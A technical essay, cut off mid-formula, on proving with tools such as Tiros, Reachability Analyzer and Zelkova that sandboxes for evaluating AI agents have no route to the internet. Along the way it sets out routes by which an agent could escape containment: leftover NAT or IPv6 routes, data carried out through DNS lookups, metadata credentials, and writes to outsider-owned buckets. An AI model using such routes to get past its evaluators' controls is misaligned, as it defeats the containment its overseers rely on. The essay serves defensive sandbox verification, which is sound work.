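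The example environment could have the same weakness. Its agents send requests to the package mirror, which sits in a subnet with internet access. Suppose the mirror has its own identity, mirror-role, and whoever set it up copied a broad policy that lets mirror-role read every storage folder. The egress property still holds, and a check of agent-role still passes because it doesn't cover mirror-role. But if an agent found a way to make the mirror act for it, the agent could read every folder too. The policy check should therefore cover the identity of every machine that agents can contact, as well as the agents' own.

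### Errors in firewall rules

Measuring how common such faults are requires looking at many configurations, which companies rarely show to outsiders. Avishai Wool, a computer scientist at Tel Aviv University, had access to some through a firewall-audit company that he co-founded. *A Quantitative Study of Firewall Configuration Errors* (Wool, 2004) checked 37 sets of firewall rules, collected in 2000 and 2001, for 12 kinds of error. Nine of the 12 appeared in more than half of the firewalls. Almost 80% of the firewalls let any type of service in from outside and allowed insecure access to the firewall itself.

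A larger follow-up, *Firewall Configuration Errors Revisited* (2009), appeared in 2010 as *Trends in Firewall Configuration Errors*. It covered 36 kinds of error in 84 rule sets, collected between 2003 and 2005 from two manufacturers' firewalls. Of these firewalls, 42% allowed inbound Microsoft file-sharing traffic, a common route for internet worms at the time, and more than 60% had a rule allowing any service to any destination.

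The samples were small, and Wool warns that they may be biased towards bad configurations because they came from organisations willing to pay for an audit or audit software. Some apparently felt that their rules had become too complex to manage. The data are also more than twenty years old and come from office firewalls, so the percentages are not estimates for today's cloud networks.

The link between complexity and errors may be more durable, since it appeared in both studies. For one manufacturer's firewalls, the follow-up measures complexity as

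$$FC = (\text{rules} \times \text{network interfaces}) + \text{named objects},$$

where an object is a machine or group of machines that the rules refer to. For the other manufacturer it uses the number of lines in the configuration file, less 50. The fitted line is

$$\text{errors} \approx 8 \log_{10}(FC) - 10.$$

The formula predicts about 14 of the 36 kinds of error for a firewall with a complexity of 1,000, about six for one with a complexity of 100, and none at about 18 or below. The firewall on a container in the example environment has three rules, one interface and a few named addresses, so its complexity is below 18 and the formula would predict no errors.

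This supports keeping sandboxes simple, but a simple sandbox still needs to be checked. Two of the simplest rule sets in the 2004 study had six or more errors. The number of errors is also a poor measure of a sandbox's safety, because one wrong rule may be enough to let an agent reach the internet.

### Outbound rules

Of Wool's 36 errors, 21 concern inbound traffic, nine concern outbound traffic, five concern traffic between internal networks, and the last is the rule allowing any service to any destination. Wool explains that the focus on inbound traffic matches the firewall's perceived main job of keeping attackers out. Yet the outbound results were, in Wool's words, "apparently worse". More than 80% of the firewalls let over 256 addresses send e-mail directly to the outside, although only mail servers should do so. More than 60% allowed outbound file-sharing services, which rarely have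 any business use.

Even these figures are of little use for judging sandboxes, because the nine outbound errors on Wool's list leave out the fault that matters most for a sandbox, which is allowing ordinary web traffic. A rule that let every machine in a company connect to any address on port 443 would not count as an error. That is reasonable for an office, where employees need the web, but in the example environment the same rule would leave the route table as the only barrier between the agents and the open internet.

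Wool did not know what each company wanted its firewall to do, so the studies count violations of generally accepted practice. Where a service might be legitimate, the follow-up uses a threshold. For example, it counts an error if outsiders can send web requests to more than 256 internal addresses, because hardly any network has that many web servers. This is a sensible way to guess what a company intended, but a sandbox's owner doesn't have to guess, because they can specify the permitted destinations.

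### Scans of public storage

Researchers can examine public cloud storage without the owner's help. Continella, Polino and colleagues (2018), in *There's a Hole in that Bucket!*, tested 240,461 buckets in AWS's storage service. There is no directory of buckets, so they generated likely names from short letter combinations and dictionary words, collected links from the home pages of a million popular websites, and searched records of past domain name lookups. Their program checked each bucket's permissions without opening any files. In June 2018, anyone could list the files in 11.01% of the buckets, read files in 8.46%, and write to 2.29% (roughly 5,500 buckets).

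The percentages for reading and writing may be too low even for this sample, because the program tested those permissions only on buckets whose files it could list. It would have missed a bucket that was readable but not listable.

But many of the public buckets may have been public on purpose. AWS makes new buckets private, so someone had to open each of these, and websites often use public buckets to store images and other files. Continella and colleagues found 5,196 websites that loaded material on their home pages directly from AWS buckets. It is much harder to think of a reason for letting strangers write to a bucket, so the 2.29% that were writable are probably the best indication of real mistakes. The researchers identified 191 websites that an attacker could have altered through a writable bucket.

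The results also depend heavily on how researchers find the buckets. Cable, Izhikevich and colleagues (2023), in *Stratosphere*, trained a program on real bucket names to predict less obvious ones. It found 2.7 times as many public buckets as earlier techniques, and 5.8 times as many that gave strangers full power to write and delete. If both ratios come from the same comparison, such access was about twice as common among the public buckets it found as among those found by earlier techniques ($5.8 / 2.7 \approx 2.1$). Cable and colleagues conclude that earlier studies had largely underestimated the problem by concentrating on easily guessed names. Perhaps some owners relied on an obscure name to keep people out.

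With differences this large, it is hard to tell from two scans whether bucket security is improving. ITPro's *AWS S3 problems* reports that the security company Rapid7 had earlier found 1,951 public buckets among 12,328, or 15.8%. The 2018 figure was 11.01%. Owners may have become more careful, or the two samples may have contained different kinds of bucket.

A publicly readable bucket is a problem for a sandbox only if the agent can also write to it. The scans measured what outsiders could do, but did not measure how often an organisation gives its own machines write access to such buckets.

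### Claims about how many breaches misconfiguration causes

Wool writes in the magazine article *How to Determine Your Firewall Rule Set Complexity* that misconfiguration causes more than 95% of firewall breaches. The article then describes the study of firewall rules, which can't be the basis for that figure because it examined rule sets, not breaches. Calculating such a figure would require a list of firewall breaches and a consistent way to determine the cause of each one.

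Other figures count real cases but can't be turned into a rate. In *Massive cloud scan revealed thousands of exposed and leaky buckets*, the security company RedHunt Labs reported 23,254 misconfigured buckets from a scan of several clouds, 19,656 of them (85%) on AWS. AWS's customers may make more mistakes, or AWS may just have more buckets, or the scan may have found more of them. Telling which would require the number of buckets scanned at each provider. RedHunt Labs and Wool's company both sell security services, so they have a commercial interest in the problem looking large. That doesn't make their counts wrong, but it is a reason to ask for the denominator.

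Lists of known incidents have a different weakness because they omit breaches that never became public. In *Cloud security breaches and vulnerabilities*, christophetd (2021) collected that year's publicly disclosed breaches involving misconfigured AWS buckets, and wrote that there were probably many more. Each entry is an actual event, so the list is better evidence than an unexplained percentage. But Capital One might not have appeared on such a list for months or years if a stranger hadn't written to the bank.

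Even a complete list would depend on how its compiler defines misconfiguration. Wool defines it as a departure from good practice, while Cable and colleagues use the word only for buckets that strangers can write to and delete from. A definition based on the owner's intent is hard for an outsider to apply. Capital One's breach could be classified as a misconfigured firewall, excessive permissions, stolen credentials, or a weakness in the provider's product, but a table that allows one cause per breach would show only one of these. The indictment describes one scheme and more than 30 victims, so the same events could also be counted as one misconfiguration breach or as more than 30.

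### What carries over to AI test environments

None of these percentages can serve as a base rate for evaluation sandboxes, because none of them measures the share of supposedly offline environments that have a route to the internet. Wool's studies treat outbound web access as normal, and the bucket scans examine storage from the outside. The published figures on the 2026 incidents don't provide this rate either, because they count harmful runs rather than open environments.

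An organisation that checks its environments automatically can measure its own rate. Each launch adds one to the number checked, and each counterexample adds one to the number found open. Suppose an evaluator checks $n$ environments and finds none open. If the true rate were $q$, the chance of this result would be $(1-q)^n$. Setting that to 5% gives an upper limit of about

$$q \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

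A hundred clean results would therefore be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, and lowering that limit to 1% would take 300. This assumes that the environments are independent. If all hundred are copies of one template, they are likely to be right or wrong together, so the hundred results provide little more evidence than one.

Some of the qualitative findings seem to apply to sandboxes too. Large organisations with specialist staff get these settings wrong, and complicated configurations tend to contain more errors than simple ones. Both are reasons to check a sandbox even if its builders are competent.

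### Whether automated checks reduce breaches

None of these studies shows that automated checking reduces breaches. That would require comparing the number of breaches at organisations that use automated checks with the number at similar organisations that don't. Comparing a vendor's customers with everyone else would be misleading, because organisations may buy a checker when their settings are already poor. Wool suspected this bias in the firewall samples. Continella and colleagues built a checking tool for bucket owners, but used it to measure the problem rather than to test whether it reduced owners' mistakes.

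The closest thing to a test in this literature concerns default settings. In 2000 the manufacturer of the firewalls in Wool's first study released a version with safer defaults. Firewalls running older versions averaged 9.63 errors, and those running the new version or later averaged 7.17, about a quarter fewer. Wool had hoped for a drop of up to five errors, and suggests that many companies had upgraded the software but kept their old rules. The follow-up looked only at rules that administrators write themselves, and newer versions made no difference to those. Safer defaults therefore seem to have helped where administrators left them in place. The studies did not track whether companies with fewer errors had fewer breaches.

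The case for checking a sandbox before launch rests more on how the check works than on statistics, because a counterexample stops the run. The data don't show how often this would happen or how often engineers would override it. A check that only sends a warning is weaker because someone has to act on it, and the OCC lists ineffective handling of alerts among Capital One's failures.

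## Amazon's Tiros: proving which machines can reach the internet

Researchers were proving properties of ordinary networks before cloud providers adopted the idea. *Header Space Analysis* (Kazemian, Varghese and McKeown, 2012) treats a packet's header (its addresses, ports and similar fields) as a string of bits, and each network device as a function that changes or drops such strings. Passing a whole set of strings through these functions shows where any packet could end up, whatever protocols the network uses. *A General Approach to Network Configuration Analysis* (Fogel, Fung and colleagues, 2015) introduced Batfish, which works out from configuration files how a network would forward traffic, so engineers can find errors before deploying anything. Batfish found many misconfigurations in each of two large university networks, and the operators confirmed most of these as errors and fixed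 them.

Tiros does the same kind of analysis for virtual networks on AWS. Backes and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, describe it as the first complete translation of AWS networking into logic. Amazon's customers already use products built on it, so an evaluator who rents machines from AWS doesn't have to write a verifier to check a sandbox. But the products check for different things, and some would miss an open route out of a sandbox.

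### From settings to logic

Tiros starts from a snapshot of the customer's settings and turns each setting into a *fact*. If machine 1234 is in a subnet called "web", the snapshot includes the fact hasSubnet(instance1234, subnetweb). *Rules* describe how AWS's components behave. In 2019, Tiros had more than 240 rules, which used about 200 predicates (relations such as hasSubnet).

Backes and colleagues give the example of SSH, a protocol for running commands on another machine. Someone who can log in to one machine may be able to log in to the next one from there, and two rules cover every chain of this kind:

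$$\mathrm{canSshTunnel}(I_1,I_2) \leftarrow \mathrm{canSsh}(I_1,I_2)$$

$$\mathrm{canSshTunnel}(I_1,I_2) \leftarrow \mathrm{canSshTunnel}(I_1,I_3) \wedge \mathrm{canSshTunnel}(I_3,I_2)$$

The arrow means "if". The second rule refers to itself, so it covers chains of any length.

Each query is another formula. Some queries look up settings, such as whether any machine in a subnet has a particular label. Others check paths, such as whether anyone on the public internet can reach a machine over SSH. An evaluator needs path queries to rule out internet access, but lookups are also useful.

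Rules and facts of this form make up a language called Datalog, and a program called Soufflé derives everything that follows from them. For path queries, Tiros can instead use MonoSAT, an SMT solver that works with graphs. Each component (a machine, a subnet, a gateway) is a node, and each possible hop between two components is an edge that can be open or closed. Constraints tie the edges to the packet's header. For the container at 10.0.1.15 in the example environment, one constraint would be

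$$\mathrm{source} \neq 10.0.1.15 \;\Rightarrow\; \neg\,\mathrm{edge}(\text{network interface},\ \text{agent subnet}).$$

A packet can therefore leave this container only if its source address is the container's own. To pose the query, Tiros adds a start node with edges to all the sources and an end node with edges from all the destinations, then checks whether any packet header allows a path from start to end. This way, a single query can cover every agent machine and every exit.

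*ACORN* (2022) explains why MonoSAT suits this problem. Reachability is *monotonic*, meaning that opening more edges never cuts off a reachable node. If the solver has closed a few edges and finds no path to the internet even with all the undecided edges open, then no combination of those undecided edges can create a path, and the solver can skip checking the combinations.

NAT gateways change a packet's source address, and one set of header variables can't hold both the old and new addresses. Tiros therefore makes several copies of the graph, each with its own header variables, as Bayless, Backes and colleagues explain in *Debugging Network Reachability with Blocked Paths*. A packet that enters a NAT gateway in one copy comes out in the next copy with its new address.

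### Speed and scale

Backes and colleagues compared the solvers on 10,000 randomly chosen customer snapshots from December 2018. MonoSAT took 1.39 seconds in the median case and 2.6 seconds at worst, while Soufflé took 5.1 seconds in the median case and 45.1 seconds at worst. They also tried Vampire, a general theorem prover, but it did not scale because network models contain large finite sets, which Vampire has to handle as very long clauses.

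MonoSAT could usually handle artificial networks of 100,000 machines, which Soufflé never could. But on one network of 10,000 machines, Soufflé finished in 81 seconds and MonoSAT took almost an hour. The query was for every open path from the internet, and MonoSAT needs a separate call for each of the vast number of paths in that network.

An evaluator checking a sandbox would rarely have this problem, because a single open path is enough to stop the launch. If there is none, one "unsatisfiable" answer shows that. Bayless and colleagues later timed 1,000 real queries that returned "unreachable". The solver took 2.1 seconds on average and at most 7.4 seconds in 99% of cases. At that average, checking 5,000 environments one after another would take about three hours, within the 48 to 72 hours that Irregular typically has for a set of tests.

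### What Amazon's products check

Amazon Inspector, which scans customers' machines for weaknesses, has used Tiros since 2018. According to AWS's *Amazon Inspector finding types*, Inspector looks for open paths to a customer's machines from the edges of the virtual network, such as an internet gateway or a peering connection, and repeats the scan every 12 hours. A sandbox owner needs to check for paths in the other direction, from the machines to the internet. A NAT gateway blocks connections started from outside, so a sandbox with an open route through one could pass Inspector's network check even though its agents could browse the web.

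Reachability Analyzer checks whether a source can reach a destination, both chosen by the user. The source can be a container's network interface and the destination the internet gateway, so the tool can check egress. According to AWS's launch announcement, it considers all possible paths between the two and displays the shortest if there are several. Bayless and colleagues call the analysis complete for the AWS features it supports, meaning it will find a path if one exists. A user can therefore treat "not reachable" as a proof rather than a failed search.

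But the proof covers only the chosen pair. A sandbox with 200 containers and one internet gateway needs 200 analyses, and AWS's *Reachability Analyzer* (2026) says customers pay for each. Checking one container and assuming the others are the same would miss an extra firewall rule that someone gave another container while debugging. Tiros could cover all 200 in one query through its start and end nodes, but Reachability Analyzer doesn't offer this.

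Network Access Analyzer works with groups of resources. A customer describes a kind of path, such as any path from the agent subnet to an internet gateway, and the tool reports matching paths. This is closer to the egress property, but AWS promises only a "best effort" to return a representative set of findings (*How Network Access Analyzer works*, 2026). Two runs on an unchanged network may return different findings. The tool also limits the length of the paths it reports and covers one account and one region at a time. An empty list is good evidence that no matching path exists, but weaker than Reachability Analyzer's answer about a single pair.

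Network Access Analyzer also reports nothing if any one component blocks the path, according to AWS's *Create a report of Network Access Analyzer findings for inbound internet access*. A clean result therefore doesn't show how many components block the path.

Backes and colleagues report that the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates worked with AWS to build a custom tool that uses Tiros to check new network designs before anyone deploys them. The tool proves that an intruder would have no network path for sending the fund's data out. An evaluator could use the same kind of check, treating the AI agent as the intruder.

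### Closing the example environment one route at a time

Suppose an engineer copies the example environment for a new test. The copy keeps two subnets from the original, 10.0.1.0/24 for the agents and 10.0.2.0/24 for the services. Its NAT gateway is in a third subnet, 10.0.3.0/24, and has the private address 10.0.3.5 and the public address 198.51.100.7. That subnet's route table sends traffic for outside addresses to an internet gateway.

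The engineer makes three mistakes. To install software, they give the agent subnet a route to the NAT gateway and forget to remove it. They switch on IPv6 for the copy, using a template that includes a route to the internet gateway. And they leave the containers with the default outbound firewall rule, which, according to AWS, allows all traffic. The agent subnet's route table now looks like this:

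| Destination | Next device |
|---|---|
| 10.0.0.0/16 | local (stays inside the virtual network) |
| 0.0.0.0/0 (every IPv4 address) | NAT gateway |
| 2001:db8:0:100::/56 | local |
| ::/0 (every IPv6 address) | internet gateway |

When several entries cover the same address, AWS uses the most specific one, so traffic for 10.0.2.20 stays inside even though 0.0.0.0/0 covers it too.

A much simplified version of Tiros's rules is enough to find the open paths. Let $\mathrm{out}(m,d)$ mean that machine $m$ can send a packet to the outside address $d$. Let $\mathrm{next}(m,d,g)$ mean that the route table of $m$'s subnet sends traffic for $d$ to device $g$. A packet can get out in two ways:

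$$\mathrm{out}(m,d) \leftarrow \mathrm{next}(m,d,\text{internet gateway}) \wedge \mathrm{allow}(m,d) \wedge \mathrm{public}(m,d)$$

$$\mathrm{out}(m,d) \leftarrow \mathrm{next}(m,d,\text{NAT gateway}) \wedge \mathrm{allow}(m,d) \wedge \mathrm{out}(\text{NAT gateway},d)$$

Here $\mathrm{allow}(m,d)$ means that the firewall permits the traffic, and $\mathrm{public}(m,d)$ means that $m$ has a public address of the same type as $d$ (IPv4 or IPv6), which an internet gateway requires. A solution to the query is a machine $m$ in $A$ and an address $d$ outside the virtual network such that $\mathrm{out}(m,d)$ holds.

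With all the routes in place, the solver returns "satisfiable". One counterexample is a packet from 10.0.1.15 to port 443 at 203.0.113.9. The only IPv4 entry that covers this address is 0.0.0.0/0, so the packet goes to the NAT gateway. The NAT gateway has a public address and a route to the internet gateway, so the first rule gives $\mathrm{out}(\text{NAT gateway}, 203.0.113.9)$. The second rule then gives $\mathrm{out}(10.0.1.15, 203.0.113.9)$. On the way, the packet's source address changes from 10.0.1.15 to 10.0.3.5 and then to 198.51.100.7.

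*After the engineer removes the NAT route*, no IPv4 packet can get out, because the only IPv4 entry left covers local addresses. The query is still satisfiable because the container also has the IPv6 address 2001:db8:0:101::15, and the ::/0 entry sends a packet for 2001:db8:ffff::9 straight to the internet gateway. The container's IPv6 address is public, so the packet doesn't need a NAT gateway and the first rule applies.

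*After the engineer removes the ::/0 route too*, only the local entries are left. A violating packet would have to satisfy

$$\underbrace{(d \in 10.0.0.0/16 \;\vee\; d \in \text{2001:db8:0:100::/56})}_{\text{routes}} \;\wedge\; \underbrace{d \notin 10.0.0.0/16 \;\wedge\; d \notin \text{2001:db8:0:100::/56}}_{\text{violation}},$$

which is impossible. The solver returns "unsatisfiable", and the agents have no route to the internet.

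A tool that models only IPv4 gives a different answer at the middle step:

| Routes out of the agent subnet | IPv4-only model | Model with IPv4 and IPv6 |
|---|---|---|
| NAT route and IPv6 route | Satisfiable | Satisfiable |
| IPv6 route only | Unsatisfiable | Satisfiable |
| None | Unsatisfiable | Unsatisfiable |

Network Access Analyzer, like Reachability Analyzer, checks only IPv4 paths. An engineer who relied on either tool after removing the NAT route would see a clean result and might launch the test while the agents could still reach the internet over IPv6. The engineer can rule this out with a lookup instead of a path query, by confirming that no machine in $A$ has an IPv6 address.

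### How many settings keep the agents in

The copy now passes, but its firewall still allows all outbound traffic. If someone restored the NAT route, the agents would be back online.

Reachability Analyzer can help detect this. When it finds no path, it looks for a *blocked path*, which would connect the source to the destination if the customer changed certain settings, and lists those settings. Bayless and colleagues designed this for people who want a connection and can't get one, but a sandbox owner can use the same list to count the barriers along that path. The path through the NAT gateway needs one change in the copy, a new route, and two in the original environment, where the firewall also blocks public addresses.

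Even when the list is long, a sandbox may be close to reaching the internet, because another path may need fewer changes. The property that Bayless and colleagues define ensures only that every setting on the list must change to open the path shown, although they write that this path has the fewest possible blocking reasons. In their own example, the path that the tool might show first needs both a new firewall rule and a public address, while a longer path through a NAT gateway needs only a route. A careful owner would repeat the query for each NAT gateway, requiring the path to pass through it.

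The diagnosis also fails fairly often. Among the 1,000 unreachable queries, it produced a complete blocked path for 63% and a partial one for 7%. It produced none for the rest, mostly because the two ends were in unconnected networks. For a sandbox, that separation is reassuring, since no change to a single route or firewall rule would connect the two.

### Resources that the analysis does not model

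Some gaps in these tools cause only false alarms. For example, Network Access Analyzer ignores the rules of AWS Network Firewall, a separate filtering product, so it may report a path that the firewall blocks. Gaps that hide a real path are more serious for a sandbox, and AWS documents several.

Both tools can miss part of a path that leaves the network they model. Reachability Analyzer traces a path only as far as a transit gateway Connect attachment, a link often used to join outside network equipment. Network Access Analyzer doesn't report paths through resources in other accounts or regions, or through Direct Connect, AWS's private line to a customer's own building. An agent could therefore reach the internet through a company's office network without either tool showing the whole path. The simplest fix is to give the sandbox no such links, and a lookup can confirm that it has none. If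 it needs one, someone has to check the network at the other end too.

Network Access Analyzer also can't follow a path through a customer's own machine that forwards other machines' packets. AWS drops these forwarded packets unless an administrator turns off a setting called the source/destination check. Verification should therefore confirm that this check is on for every machine that agents can contact. But the check doesn't stop a program from accepting a request and making its own new connection, as the package mirror in the example environment does.

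Neither tool reports traffic mirroring. If mirrored packets go to a machine with internet access, the agent's data has left the sandbox even though the original packets have not. A lookup can confirm that nobody is mirroring traffic from the machines in $A$.

### Traffic that firewall rules do not filter

The network itself leaves other gaps, because a machine can reach a few of AWS's own services whatever its firewall rules are. AWS's *Control subnet traffic with network access control lists* gives the same exceptions for network access lists as AWS gives for security groups, including name resolution, instance metadata, address assignment, clock synchronisation and Windows licence activation. A proof about routes and firewall rules doesn't cover these services, so each one needs its own control or has to be included in the trusted base.

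*Name resolution* is the most important exception for a sandbox, because lookups can carry data out even when there is no route to the internet. In March 2026, AWS updated its documentation to say that the "Sandbox" mode of its code-running tool for AI agents allowed name resolution. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms* reports that AWS considered this intended behaviour rather than a vulnerability and did not issue a patch.

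The control is DNS Firewall, a filter inside the resolver. As AWS explains, it goes through its rules in order of priority and applies the first one that matches the name. If none matches, it lets the query through. For a set $L$ of approved names, the property is

$$\forall n \notin L:\quad \mathrm{action}(\mathrm{first}(n)) = \text{block},$$

where $\mathrm{first}(n)$ is the first rule that matches the name $n$. In the example environment, rule 10 could allow the names of the three services and rule 20 could block every name. A lookup of example.com passes over rule 10 and stops at rule 20. Without rule 20, it would match nothing and go through. It would also go through if someone had set rule 20 to "alert" for a trial and never changed it back, because an alert only records the query.

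According to AWS's *DNS Firewall VPC configuration*, the filter blocks queries by default if it stops working, but customers can choose to let them through instead. The property therefore has to include this setting.

DNS Firewall rules apply to a whole virtual network. The package mirror has to look up public software registries, but it shares a resolver with the agents, so if the engineer approves the registries' names for the mirror, the agents can look them up too. To keep the registries off the agents' approved list, the engineer could give the mirror its own resolver or move it to a separate virtual network.

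The name filter doesn't replace the egress property either. AWS's *Network architecture*, which describes a sample set-up for coding agents, notes that DNS Firewall doesn't stop direct connections to a numerical address. Routes and firewall rules have to stop those, with the filter handling the lookups they can't block.

*Instance metadata* is a service that gives a machine information about itself and the credentials for its role. The credentials stolen in the Capital One breach came from this service. Firewall rules can't block it, but each machine has settings that can restrict it or switch it off. AWS now treats access through version 1 of the service as a misconfiguration. Version 2 requires the caller to request a token first, so it is harder for an outsider to trick a server into fetching credentials. This helps much less against an agent that runs commands on the machine, because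 the agent can request a token too.

For a sandbox, the property should be that, on every machine in $A$, the service is either off or supplies only credentials the agents are supposed to have. Containers can get credentials from a separate metadata service, which needs the same check. Access policies determine what the credentials allow, and AWS has a different solver for those policies.

The remaining exceptions are hard to turn into a property, because the evaluator can't inspect how AWS runs its clocks or licence servers. The proof has to assume that these services don't pass an agent's data to the outside. That seems reasonable, but the evaluator should write the assumption down.

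| Gap | Control | Property to check |
|---|---|---|
| IPv6 traffic | Address settings | No machine in $A$ has an IPv6 address |
| Links to other networks | Peering, transit gateway and private-line settings | There are none, or the far network passes the same check |
| Machines that forward packets | Source/destination check | It is on for every machine that agents can contact |
| Traffic mirroring | Mirroring settings | Nobody mirrors traffic from machines in $A$ |
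| Name resolution | DNS Firewall | The first matching rule blocks every unapproved name, and failures block all names |
| Instance and container metadata | Metadata settings | The service is off or supplies only the agents' own credentials |
| Clocks, address assignment, licences | None among the firewall rules | None; the proof assumes that AWS runs them safely |

An evaluator can check most of these properties by looking them up in the snapshot, and so could add them to the launch check without waiting for AWS to extend its tools.

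### Keeping the model true to the network

All of this depends on the rules matching what AWS's network really does. Batfish's developers describe how hard this is in *Lessons from the evolution of the Batfish configuration analysis tool* (Brown, Fogel and colleagues, 2023). Most of their errors came from router behaviour that manufacturers had never documented, such as what a router does when a setting refers to a list of rules that doesn't exist. Software updates that change a router's behaviour, which they say people usually blame for inaccurate models, were rarely the problem.

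By 2019 they were testing unusual configurations in an emulator and comparing the results with their model. Brown and colleagues say that this greatly reduced the errors but doesn't guarantee that the model matches reality. They also found that even an inaccurate model can uncover serious mistakes. That is a good reason to use such a tool to look for bugs, but it helps less with a sandbox, where the owner wants to rely on the tool when it finds nothing.

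Amazon should have an easier task, since it builds the network as well as the model and its engineers can look up undocumented behaviour. But the network keeps growing, and the rules have to be updated for each addition. AWS already had more than 30 kinds of networking component in 2019. Backes and colleagues report how fast Tiros runs, but not how often its answers agree with live traffic. They do maintain separate versions of the rules for each solver. If two solvers disagree about the same network, at least one version must be wrong, so comparing them would be an easy way to find errors, though it would miss mistakes that the experts repeated in every version.

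Amazon has described a more thorough method for its storage service. In *High Fidelity Models for Large Scale Stateful Services (Operational Systems)*, Jaber, Jin and colleagues test the service against a reference model of how it should behave. A similar test for networks would use the model to predict whether a packet can arrive, send the packet, and compare the outcome with the prediction.

AWS now sells part of such a test. Its *Network Scanning in Security Hub* contrasts analyzing settings, which shows what "could be reachable", with a scan that checks what actually is. The scan tries to connect to customers' machines from outside, over IPv4 and on a short list of ports, so it can't test whether an agent can get out. An evaluator would have to send the probes from inside the sandbox. In the copy of the example environment, an IPv6 probe sent after the NAT route was gone would have reached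 the internet, which would have contradicted the IPv4-only result and revealed the gap in the model.

Live traffic can also differ from the settings for a while after a change. AWS's *Amazon EC2 security group connection tracking* explains that when a customer removes a security group rule, existing connections continue until they time out. If an engineer closed the firewall during a run, an agent could keep using an old connection even though the solver correctly reported that the new rules allow no path. Starting new containers after the check avoids this problem.

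Sometimes Reachability Analyzer can't read a setting and assumes a value instead. AWS's *Reachability Analyzer additional detail codes* lists the messages the tool shows when this happens, which tell the user to verify the assumption. People tend to ignore these messages when the main result is the one they wanted, so a launch script should treat any unverified assumption as a failed check.

The solver is easier to check than the rules. *DRAT Proofs of Unsatisfiability for SAT Modulo Monotonic Theories* (2024) describes MonoProof, which produces a proof when the answer is "unsatisfiable" so that a separate program can verify it. MonoProof worked on a set of hard Tiros queries that AWS had collected from real use over several weeks. Those queries are confidential, so outsiders can repeat the test only on artificial networks. With such a proof, a sandbox owner no longer has to trust MonoSAT's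 search, but still has to trust the rules and the snapshot that went into the formula.

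## Amazon's Zelkova: proving what credentials and access policies allow

With the last open route gone, agents in the example environment can't send packets to the internet, but they can still send requests to the storage endpoint at 10.0.2.30. The storage service behind it holds other AWS customers' buckets as well as the evaluator's, and each request specifies a bucket. An agent can therefore send data out of the sandbox if AWS grants its request to write a file to another customer's bucket.

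Access policies determine whether AWS grants a request. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano et al., 2018) describes Zelkova, a tool that translates these policies into formulas and passes them to SMT solvers.

### From allow and deny to a formula

A request has a *principal* (the identity making it), an action, a resource and some context, such as the network it comes from. Each statement in a policy allows or denies the requests that match its principals, actions, resources and conditions. Write $[\![S]\!]$ for the claim that a request matches statement $S$. AWS's rule, at least one matching allow and no matching deny, then becomes

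$$\Bigl(\bigvee_{S \in \text{Allow}} [\![S]\!]\Bigr) \;\wedge\; \neg\Bigl(\bigvee_{S \in \text{Deny}} [\![S]\!]\Bigr).$$

The order of the statements does not matter, but any deny statement can cancel part of any allow statement, so someone who reads a long policy one statement at a time can easily misjudge what it allows.

Backes and colleagues give the example of a bucket of course files called cs240. Policy $X$ lets students read the exam, and lets teaching assistants read the exam and the answers. Policy $Y$ lets everyone read every file, except that students can't read the answers. For a principal $p$, action $a$ and resource $r$, policy $Y$ is

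$$a = \text{getObject} \;\wedge\; \text{“cs240/” prefixOf } r \;\wedge\; \neg(p = \text{students} \wedge r = \text{“cs240/Answer.pdf”}).$$

Policy $Y$ looks careful because it keeps the answers from the students, but it lets any stranger read them.

To find out whether a policy $P$ permits anything that a policy $Q$ forbids, Zelkova checks whether

$$\exists\, \text{request}:\quad P(\text{request}) \wedge \neg Q(\text{request}).$$

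The formula $X \wedge \neg Y$ is unsatisfiable because $Y$ allows everything that $X$ allows. But $Y \wedge \neg X$ is satisfiable, for example by a stranger's request for cs240/Answer.pdf. By checking both formulas, Zelkova can report whether one policy is less permissive than the other, more permissive, equivalent or incomparable. The 2018 version reported only this result, and its developers planned to add the offending request later.

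The specification $Q$ is an access policy, so a security team doesn't have to learn a new language to write it. Suppose a university wants files read only from its own virtual network. It writes a $Q$ that allows reads from that network and allows all other actions from anywhere. Any request that satisfies $P \wedge \neg Q$ is then a read from outside the network.

### Text patterns and missing values

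Most of the difficulty is in reasoning about text. Policies use the wildcards \* (any number of characters) and ? (exactly one character), and the solver has to account for every string that a pattern could match. Zelkova turns simple patterns into conditions on how a string begins, what it contains and how it ends. These conditions can admit strings that the pattern doesn't match. For example, abc begins with ab and ends with bc but doesn't match ab\*bc, so Zelkova has to exclude it explicitly.

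With wildcards, the problem is PSPACE-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. In practice, most policies are simple. Backes and colleagues found that Zelkova answered 99% of a million randomly chosen questions within 160 milliseconds. Zelkova runs several solvers at once and takes the first answer. It returns "unknown" if the solvers time out or the policy contains something it can't handle.

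Conditions can also fail in a way that is easy to overlook. Backes and colleagues compare two policies for a message queue that both seem to accept messages from only one source, called mytopic. One uses an operator with the prefix ForAllValues, which AWS interprets as

$$\text{source exists} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{source} = \text{mytopic}.$$

A request that gives no source satisfies this condition automatically, so anyone can send a message to the queue. Zelkova correctly marks this queue as open to the world and the other as closed. A sandbox policy meant to restrict requests to one network could fail for the same reason, and a reviewer might miss the error because the policy names the right network.

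### Closing the storage endpoint in the example environment

AWS lets customers attach a policy to a private endpoint. A request sent through the endpoint then needs permission from that policy as well as any other permission it requires. The example policies below use Zelkova's simplified notation.

The engineer starts with agent-role, whose policy allows reads from eval-tasks and writes to eval-results. The solver confirms that agent-role can't use any other bucket. But the agent might instead use an outsider's credentials that it finds in a software package, or send a request with no credentials to a bucket that accepts writes from anyone. In both cases the policy on agent-role doesn't apply. The outsider controls the other policies involved, so the engineer has to assume that they allow the request and that only the endpoint policy can block it.

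The specification $Q$ is that every request through the endpoint concerns one of the evaluator's two buckets:

$$\text{“eval-tasks/” prefixOf } r \;\vee\; \text{“eval-results/” prefixOf } r.$$

It covers reads as well as writes, because the name of a requested file can itself carry information to the bucket's owner.

*Suppose the endpoint policy allows everything.* The solver then returns a counterexample, such as

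$$p = \text{outsider}, \quad a = \text{putObject}, \quad r = \text{“outsider-bucket/notes.txt”}.$$

After the engineer changes the allowed resources to eval-tasks\* and eval-results\*, the check is still satisfiable, for example by $r = \text{“eval-results-copy/notes.txt”}$. AWS customers share one pool of bucket names, so an outsider could create a bucket called eval-results-copy. A tester who tried a few unrelated bucket names would see every request fail and might conclude that the endpoint was closed.

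*The engineer adds the missing slashes and names the principal and action for each bucket.* A violating request would now have to satisfy

$$\begin{aligned}
&\bigl[(p = \text{agent-role} \wedge a = \text{getObject} \wedge \text{“eval-tasks/” prefixOf } r)\\
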